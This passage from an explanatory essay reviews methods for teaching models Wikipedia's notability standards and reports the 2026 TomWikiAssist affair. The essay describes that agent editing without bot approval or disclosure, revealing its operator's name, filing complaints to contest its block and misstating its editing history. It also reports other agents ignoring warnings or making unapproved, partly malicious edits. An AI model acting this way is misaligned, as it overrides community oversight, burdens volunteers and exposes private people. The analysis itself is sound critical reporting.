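An accepted reply identical to *x* adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The number σ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. The program then pairs replies, treats the one with the higher sum in each pair as preferred, and trains a language model on the pairs.

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on seven subreddits where votes showed which of two replies readers preferred. With *k* set to 150, the denser reply was preferred 57% to 72% of the time. A model trained on human preferences picked the preferred reply 65% to 80% of the time. The gap was small on r/AskHistorians (72% against 74%) and large on r/AskCulinary (57% against 72%). Density generally predicted preferences better where readers agreed more strongly.

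The past replies in this check included both preferred and less popular ones. Density therefore measured how typical a reply was, and typical replies were somewhat more popular. Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating disorder support groups and for Russian-language forums that document a conflict. Three language models acting as judges chose the results over those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same text in only about 54% to 58% of comparisons.

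Typicality could easily mislead an agent about the guitarist. Wikipedia has many short articles on musicians with a few local sources, and some survive because no experienced editor has looked at them. The guitarist's article would resemble these and get a high score. An article about a maker of a rare instrument might score low even with much better sources, because few accepted articles resemble it.

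### Turning decisions back into rules

Constitutional AI is a method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run it backwards. They start with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and look for a list of at most *n* principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices:

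best list = the list *c* that maximises agreement(people's choices, model's choices given *c*)

The program prompts a language model to suggest principles that could explain why people chose one answer over the other in each pair. It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each one matches people's choices. It drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs and ranks the rest by the number of matches minus the number of mismatches.

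The method can recover simple rules. Findeis and colleagues built a set of 30 choices from three arbitrary principles, one of which was to prefer cats to dogs, and the method's lists of principles often came close to the originals. In a harder test, they reversed people's real choices so that a model's usual preferences would give wrong answers. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% with a list learned from 65 examples. When the choices were not reversed, the list gave no real improvement, because GPT-4o already followed most of the preferences.

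Suppose somebody adapted the method to single articles and tested two candidate rules on 100 deletion decisions:

| Invented rule | Right | Wrong | Doesn't apply | Right minus wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep a subject covered by three newspaper items | 40 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Delete a subject whose every source is a short local notice | 12 | 2 | 86 | 10 |

The rules give opposite answers for the guitarist. The first ranks higher because it applies more often, but it is right in only 62% of the cases where it applies, compared with 86% for the second. A model given both rules would have to choose between them without guidance from the list. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) identifies this combining step as missing from earlier work and treats it as separate from finding the principles and applying them.

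The 10% threshold would be a particular problem on Wikipedia because it would drop narrow rules, such as those on astronomical objects, that voters cite successfully in the few discussions they cover.

A rule may fit past decisions without having played any part in them. Findeis and colleagues found that some lists of rules included instructions to prefer wordy or repetitive answers, which the people making the choices probably never intended. They call the lists a "lossy" summary and note that several lists may fit the same data equally well.

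*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) looks for unwritten criteria at the level of single words. It trains a classifier on each subreddit's past comment removals. Each classifier gives every term in the vocabulary a score, and the paper compares these scores across communities. On Wikipedia, such a classifier might show that "local" counts against musicians, but it would not show that editors object much more to a concert preview in a local newspaper than to a long profile in the same paper.

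Writing a habit down as a rule also brings back Hart's problem of general terms. An experienced editor can see from the album review that four sentences are too few, but a reader of the rule has to decide what "short" means. Still, editors can read the rule, argue about it and change it, which they can't do with a set of weights. Wikipedia's data also has an advantage over the chatbot data, because many voters give reasons that a program could compare with the rules it infers.

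### Predicting individual editors

All of these methods combine many people's judgements into one. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts what each person would say and lets the developer choose whose opinions count. Its model predicts a person's rating of a comment by combining vectors for the comment, the rater, and the groups the rater belongs to, defined by traits such as age or political affiliation.

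The developer then specifies what kinds of people should sit on a jury, usually of 12. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of the averages. It also reports how often the juries disagreed with one another.

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings for each comment. On new comments, their predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A conventional classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version that used people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

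They then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries for an imaginary platform. On average, each of the 16 juries that could be analysed changed 13.6% of the conventional classifier's decisions. The changes tended to involve comments that the original raters had disagreed about.

Deletion votes are signed, so a developer could build something similar for Wikipedia. Editors fall into a strict and a generous camp. Suppose the model gives each strict editor an 80% chance of wanting the guitarist's article deleted and each generous editor a 30% chance. On the same evidence, a panel with six of each averages 55%, which means Delete, and a panel with three strict editors and nine generous ones averages 42.5%, which means Keep.

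The deletion archive would be less suitable than Gordon and colleagues' ratings because each of their raters had judged at least 20 comments, while most editors in the archive have contributed only a few times. The model would therefore be much less accurate for most editors than for the regulars. Editors also choose which discussions to join, so someone who votes only when they want to keep an article about a musician may look more lenient than they are.

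Simulated jurors don't talk to one another, either. If a real editor found a long magazine profile of the guitarist, some Delete voters would change their minds. The predicted votes wouldn't change unless someone reran the model with the new source.

### Letting editors build the test

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that lets Wikipedia's editors choose the examples that a model has to match, label them and argue about the labels. Kuo and colleagues tried it on edits that might damage an article, which is a different question from notability.

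The program adds a panel to the page where editors already check recent changes. An editor marks a change as damaging or not, says whether it was made in good faith, and can record low confidence. These individual labels stay in the dataset. Each edit also has a primary label meant to reflect consensus. Any editor can change this label, and it has its own discussion page. The program doesn't set the primary label by majority, because Wikipedia's editors hold that polling can't replace discussion.

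Twelve editors used Wikibench for about a week and labelled 757 edits. To check the results, Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits whose Wikibench labels differed from those in an older dataset, where each label came from one person working alone. Five other editors discussed these edits without seeing either label. Their conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than they matched the older ones.

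Wikibench's new labels reversed the ranking of two programs that find damaging edits. ORES was trained on editors' explicit labels, while its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, was trained on which edits other people reverted. When Revert-Risk's developers tested both programs on reverts, it outperformed ORES in almost every scenario. On Wikibench's labels, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The score is the chance that a program rates a random damaging edit as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

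Reverts can mislead a program. In one case, somebody removed vandalism and the vandal undid the repair. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the repair would be reverted, but a patroller who relied on that prediction would have suspected the wrong person. The comparison somewhat favours ORES, which was trained on labels for the same judgement that the test measured.

The participants also rewrote the definition of damage after they disagreed about whether adding too many links damages an article. The new definition made "not damaging" the default when an edit leaves an article neither better nor worse. Editors who labelled the guitarist's article might similarly find that they disagreed about concert previews, and agree on how to count them before labelling the next musician's article.

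This takes a lot of volunteers' time, and judging a subject's notability takes longer than judging an edit. Participants also pointed out that the 757 edits are not a representative sample. One of them worried that less prominent editors would follow the "big guys" whose labels they could see. A version for notability could hide other people's labels until an editor had submitted their own.

### What the model should aim at

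Each method needs a definition of the right answer, and when editors disagree, the possible definitions give different answers. Suppose ten editors vote on the guitarist, six for Delete and four for Keep. Closers seldom go against such a majority, but this one discounts two Delete votes cast without a reason. That leaves four on each side, so the closer finds no consensus and the article stays. A year later somebody nominates it for deletion again, and a larger group deletes it.

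| Target | Right answer for the first discussion |
|---|---|
| The majority | Delete |
| The closer | Keep |
| The spread of views | 60% Delete, 40% Keep |
| The decision that later holds up | Delete |

The majority is easy to count but depends on who votes. If 60% of experienced editors would delete an article and five of them happen to vote, the majority will favour Delete only 68% of the time. A model trained on majorities would learn from many labels that a different five editors would have reversed. Majority labels can also make a model look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the researchers properly counted people who disagreed with the majority.

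The closer's decision is the obvious target for an agent that has to predict whether a page will survive. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit's moderators, similarly scored six language models by whether they matched the final decision to approve or remove a comment. It tried 11 versions of the instructions on four of the models, and the smaller of those four were more sensitive to the wording, so a model's score partly reflects how its instructions were phrased.

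The spread of editors' views includes information that the other targets leave out, and it would be the most useful answer for the guitarist's fans. If they knew the article had a 60% chance of deletion, they could look for better sources before writing any more. But editors can be split for different reasons. Wikibench's confidence labels help separate cases where editors are unsure from cases where confident editors disagree. More evidence might settle the first kind, while the second may need a change to the rules.

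Decisions that last seem closest to what editors want, but it takes years to find out which ones last. Even then, a reversal may only mean that the article's subject has since become better known, and a deletion may last only because nobody contested it.

### Whether an agent should copy editors' judgement

Editors write Wikipedia's rules, maintain its articles and answer to one another for their decisions. A developer who trained an agent on a standard that seemed fairer or more sensible would be replacing the editors' judgement with their own. Copying the editors' standard is also kinder to newcomers, because an agent that told the guitarist's fans that their article deserved to exist, when editors were going to delete it, would waste the fans' time.

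The objection to learning from past decisions is that they include mistakes, and perhaps biases such as nominating women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's. Kuo and colleagues write that such records show how people have decided, "biases, errors, and all", rather than how the community thinks it should decide. Gerard and Volkova add that what a community accepts reflects the people who stayed and had influence. Those who left in frustration, perhaps after a deletion, no longer affect the record, and a group that votes together can distort it. Gerard and Volkova advise against using their own method across a whole platform.

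An agent that copies past decisions can also exaggerate editors' judgement. If editors would delete 60 of 100 articles like the guitarist's, an agent that always gives the most likely answer will vote to delete all 100. Suppose each discussion has five human votes, with an average of three for Delete. Adding the agent's vote raises the share of Delete votes from 60% to 67%. The next model trained on the archive would learn from votes that show more support for deletion than human editors had expressed, unless its developer removed the agents' votes first.

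An agent that votes often could also make a standard harder to change. If thousands of automated votes had cited the old results for schools, it would have been harder to end the presumption that schools deserve articles.

These are good reasons not to treat the archive as final, but they leave open who should correct it. In Gordon and colleagues' study, moderators chose juries in which the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the original raters, mostly because they wanted varied juries or wanted to include the people the comments targeted. The owner of a private platform is entitled to make that choice, but a developer who picked the panel for Wikipedia would in effect be setting policy without asking anyone.

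In Wikibench, editors make corrections by changing a label or a definition in public, and they have to defend the change if somebody objects. This is slower than training on the archive, and twelve volunteers can't represent everyone. The participants seem to have realised this, as they added a statement to the dataset that nobody should use it on Wikipedia outside the research project without first getting a strong consensus.

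## What happened when AI agents edited Wikipedia

In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles without first seeking consensus. This is probably the best-documented case of an agent editing Wikipedia, but it shows more about how the agent dealt with editors than about how well it judged notability.

### TomWikiAssist's articles and its block

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer at the financial firm Covexent, operated TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude. Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). In Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), Jacobs says that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent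 job of adding it.

The agent mostly wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its articles included ones on Constitutional AI, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check) and Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, calls the Long Bets page a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

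Volunteers who check new pages recognised the writing as machine-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent blogs as tom-assistant, and a post dated 7 March describes a standard warning from an editor called SecretSpectre that an edit looked like a chatbot's work and might contain invented citations. In *Being Flagged*, tom-assistant (2026) called the warning a reasonable response to a common problem, but added that SecretSpectre had judged the edit by how the text looked and had not checked the citations.

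The agent then disclosed on its user page that an AI agent operated the account. The blog post concedes that the agent should have done so from the start, because reviewers could then have made better decisions.

An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but only with the community's approval and a human supervisor. In *The Interrogation*, tom-assistant (2026) accepted that the agent had edited at scale without applying for approval, and called the block "Fair". Jacobs called the block an "overreaction".

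### A complaint from a blocked account

Blocked editors can usually still write on their own talk page. A few days after the block, Chaotic Enby asked the agent on its talk page what it was for, and whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own. The agent replied that Jacobs had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles, and that he had not reviewed its edits before they went live.

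The agent also gave Jacobs's full name, possibly breaking Wikipedia's rule against revealing other people's identities. The Wikipedian reports that nobody had asked for the name, but the agent's blog describes editors pressing to know who was behind the account.

After another editor tried to stop it from replying, the agent posted a formal complaint, which cited three rules:

- Under the civility rule, it objected that the editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot.
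- Under the harassment rule, it described the attempt to stop it as interference with a contributor's ability to join a discussion.
- Under the rule against personal attacks, it argued that asking who its operator was amounted to an attack on a private individual.

The agent noted that the block kept it from filing the complaint at the administrators' noticeboard, and asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it. An administrator then removed the agent's access to its talk page as well. In its blog post of 12 March, the agent wrote that editors barely mentioned the edits and asked about the agent instead, but it left out the complaint.

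### Fluent citations and a poor sense of standing

The complaint looked competent. It cited the relevant rules, tied each to a specific event and identified the right forum, which many new editors could not have done.

However, two of the three citations fitted badly. The harassment charge depended on the account being a contributor entitled to take part, but an administrator had just blocked it. Asking who runs an unapproved bot is also reasonable, since that person would have to apply for approval and supervise it. The civility charge is stronger, because name-calling makes any discussion worse, but the rule exists to help people work together and probably doesn't protect software.

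The agent also misjudged how editors would receive a complaint from it. It had accepted that the block was fair, so it had little to appeal against. An experienced editor in that position would probably have answered the questions and applied for approval. Instead, the agent asked volunteers to side with it against one of their colleagues while they were still working out what it was. Wiki Education had noted in its review of 2025 that English Wikipedia prohibits generative AI in talk-page discussions, so editors had already said they did not want this kind of contribution. Chaotic Enby's questions had invited the agent only to explain itself.

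Novices in the deletion discussions that Schneider and colleagues studied made a similar mistake when they misused policy. An agent in such a discussion could have the same problem even if it quoted the notability guideline perfectly, because whether citing a guideline helps also depends on who cites it.

There is little evidence on notability itself. Somebody later turned the Long Bets page into a redirect. Editors often do this when a subject does not merit its own article, but the reason here may have been that an AI agent wrote the page. The agent listed "judgments about notability" among its typical errors.

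The checks the agent described could not have prevented such errors, because neither tests whether a source is independent. The agent said it confirmed the details of research papers in online databases and compared its claims with the sources it cited. A paper by the inventors of Constitutional AI would pass both checks, since it exists and supports the text, but it would not help justify an article because it is not independent.

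### How much the operator steered it

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* presented the blog posts as the agent's angry response to its ban. But Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, Gizmodo reported. tom-assistant (2026) says on the blog's front page, *Tom's Notes*, that every post waits at least 24 to 48 hours before publication. This delay would have given Jacobs time to read and change the posts, though there is no evidence that he did.

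The Wikipedian adds that an editor searched public records of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed it during the dispute. Outsiders can't tell how much Jacobs's instructions shaped the complaint. If he told the agent to defend itself, he may be partly responsible for how poorly it judged its standing.

Some editors wondered whether a person was only pretending to be an agent. One replied that Wikipedia would have to respond the same way in either case. That is sensible advice for an administrator, but the case is evidence about AI only if an agent actually did the editing.

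The agent's posts are not a reliable record either. In one quoted by Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" when editors flagged it. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both report that the account started in the first week of March, which would mean the agent had been editing for only days.

One agent also does not represent the rest. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made machine-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. When challenged, it stopped without arguing, and an administrator blocked it. Agents that nobody notices leave no such record, so agents that were clumsy or unusually open about what they were are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

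### The rules before and after the block

When TomWikiAssist began editing, English Wikipedia already had a short guideline on writing articles with large language models. Editors had agreed on it in a request for comment in October 2025, and it became a guideline on 24 November, according to Willison (2025). The original version said, in two sentences, that the models can be useful but are not good at creating entirely new articles, and that nobody should use them to generate new articles "from scratch". It did not mention adding text to existing articles.

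Editors adopted a much broader version on 20 March 2026, by 44 votes to 2, although Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* gives the count as 40 to 2. It prohibits the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, and accept some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
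- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance on translation.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models kept changing after its adoption. On 22 March, it allowed "refinements" to an editor's own writing. The version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published five days later, allowed only "basic copyedits". The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so an unusual style alone does not justify sanctions.

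The agent was formally blocked under the much older requirement that bots have approval. It had already lost its talk page when it posted on 12 March, eight days before this second rule. Some press reports make the block look like enforcement of the new rule. Gizmodo opens its article with that rule and argues that the agent qualified for neither exception, though it gives the correct order of events further down. The agent's new articles also broke the November guideline, as The Wikipedian points out.

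AI agents may be part of the reason Wikipedia tightened its rules. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the broader rule, said it was a response to both people and agents (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Lebleu worried that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor. But editors would probably have tightened the rule anyway. They had been discussing agents since mid-February, before TomWikiAssist appeared, and an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* described people "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models over several months.

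The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). The guideline restricts generating article content, so it leaves open whether agents may help judge notability by reading a draft, looking for sources and telling a human editor what they found.

### Unapproved edits by other agents

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of an investigation into agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Selena Deckelmann said in the statement that none of the agents' edits went to pages "with visibility to general readers", according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Nearly all the edits were tests. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that most were in sandboxes, the pages set aside for practice.

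A few edits were potentially malicious because they seemed designed to misuse one of the site's tools. The Foundation also found failed attempts to misuse a separate note-taking service, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

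These agents were apparently not trying to write an encyclopedia, so their edits don't show whether they could recognise a notable subject. But the edits are relevant to whether Wikipedia can keep track of the agents that use it. Wikimedia's rules allow bots that are disclosed and approved, but these were neither. The Foundation had to investigate for itself months later, and even then it could only say who it believed was responsible. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how the agents interact with their services.

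### Whether an agent could start small

TomWikiAssist started with whole articles, as did some of the newcomers Zhou and colleagues interviewed. An agent could in principle start with small fixes instead, an older route known as legitimate peripheral participation.

The agent did respond to some corrections. When an editor pointed out citation errors in the article on Constitutional AI, the agent reported finding and fixing them the same day. After a single warning, it disclosed that it was an AI agent. But to learn from a mistake, the agent has to recognise the next similar case as well as repair the page.

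Limited memory makes this harder for agents. A human editor can remember why somebody objected to an earlier edit, but a language model's weights do not normally change as people use it, so an agent has to carry what it has learned in files. *Session Continuity* (tom-assistant, 2026) describes starting each session from a summary, notes or a shortened conversation, without the thinking that produced them. If an agent confidently recorded a bad judgement in one session, it would probably adopt that judgement in the next. The post is a language model's description of how it works, so it may be wrong in places, but the problem it describes would affect any agent that relies on notes.

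Suppose an editor rejects an agent's article because all its sources come from the organisation it describes. A note that says only "article rejected" is almost useless in the next session. "Rejected because the organisation wrote every source" is much better, and could also help with articles about other organisations. The post recommends notes like this, which record reasons and doubts as well as decisions. But Polanyi's point applies here too, because the editor may be unable to put the whole reason into words, and the agent can save only the part the editor states.

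Good notes would also give agents an advantage over human newcomers, who each have to learn the same correction separately. A thousand agents could share one correction, but only if somebody maintains the shared notes. If a thousand people each run their own agent, as Jacobs did, volunteers may have to correct the same mistake a thousand times.

The current rules leave few small tasks for an agent to start with. Editors may use a model to copyedit only their own writing, so an agent could not begin by correcting commas in other people's articles. It could apply for approval as a bot and do narrow technical work, which has even included creating articles. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned census data into thousands of short pages about American towns. But rambot worked through a list and did not have to decide which towns deserved an article, so an agent limited to such tasks would get no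 practice at judging notability.

An agent could practise without editing. It could record a verdict on each new Articles for Deletion (AfD) nomination, wait for the closing decision, and then read the discussion to see where its reasoning differed. This would take no volunteer time unless somebody had to explain a decision that the discussion left unclear. But nobody would correct the agent's own reasoning, so this would be more like watching than taking part.

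### Volunteers' time and someone to answer for the edits

Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put significant effort into their work so that others do not have to clean up after them. An agent can break that contract even if its articles are quite good. If it posts 40 articles a day and each takes a volunteer 15 minutes to check, volunteers need ten hours to check one day's output. A human newcomer who writes one article a week takes up 15 minutes of volunteer time a week, and may later check other people's work in return.

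People are also easier to hold responsible than agents. The Interrogation argues that Wikipedia's policies "assume a person" who can be reasoned with and who persists from one session to the next, and that the agent fits no existing role. This argument is only partly convincing, because Wikipedia already has a role for bots, in which a human seeks approval for the bot and supervises it. TomWikiAssist lacked that supervision. It promised on its user page to take responsibility for its sources, but this meant little, since an agent loses nothing when somebody blocks it and its operator can start another.

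Finding the responsible person can also be difficult, because an agent might name the wrong operator or invent one. The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible when an agent reveals someone's identity, and how editors could act on that information if they can't tell whether it is true.

Several editors object to agents for reasons that better software would not remove. Barkeep49, who supported the March rule, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians that humans write their content. David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought the rule was not strict enough. An operator who believes an agent would improve the encyclopedia can make that case to the editors, but they would not be obliged to admit the agent even if it judged notability correctly, since they would have to work with it.

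If Wikipedia refuses agents' contributions, it may lose some accurate articles on neglected subjects, and a strict ban could discourage operators from being honest. TomWikiAssist disclosed what it was and an administrator blocked it, so the next operator might decide it is safer to say nothing. One response is to make disclosure routine. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) reviews a proposal to extend Wikipedia's edit tags, short labels attached to changes, so that contributors can state how they used AI. Tags would help editors decide what to check first, but an operator who wants to hide an agent can leave them off.

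### Advice without the power to edit

In June 2026, Wales ruled out letting AI edit Wikipedia directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But he thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An agent could, for example, point out new coverage of a subject whose earlier draft had too little to show notability.

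An experiment on factual errors supports the idea. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 to find a mistake in each day's featured article for a month from 5 October. Bayer judged at least one suggested error valid in 28 of 31 articles and corrected 35 errors in all; the model made no edits. But Bayer was the only judge, and the 90% is a share of articles, not of the model's suggestions, so a model could reach it while also raising many false alarms.

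Advice is most useful when checking it takes much less time than doing the work. An agent reviewing the software company's draft could report that the New York Times article mentions the company in one sentence, and quote the sentence. An editor could confirm that in a minute. A report that no good sources exist would take much longer to check, because the editor would have to repeat the search.

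Bad advice to newcomers would also be hard to detect when it is too strict. Someone wrongly told that their subject is not notable may give up, and no editor would see the article they would have written. If an agent wrongly says that a subject is notable, a reviewer will probably reject the draft, exposing the mistake. A developer who improved the agent by studying complaints would therefore hear mostly about advice that was too lenient, and could gradually make the agent too strict. ChatGPT was too lenient in Wales's 2025 trial, when it recommended press releases.

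Another risk is that experienced editors may rely on the same agent. If five of them consult it before voting in a deletion discussion, their votes may reflect little more than one judgement. The editor closing the discussion would see a clear majority and couldn't tell that all five had used the same agent. Editors could limit this risk by forming their own view before reading the agent's answer, or by asking it only for sources.
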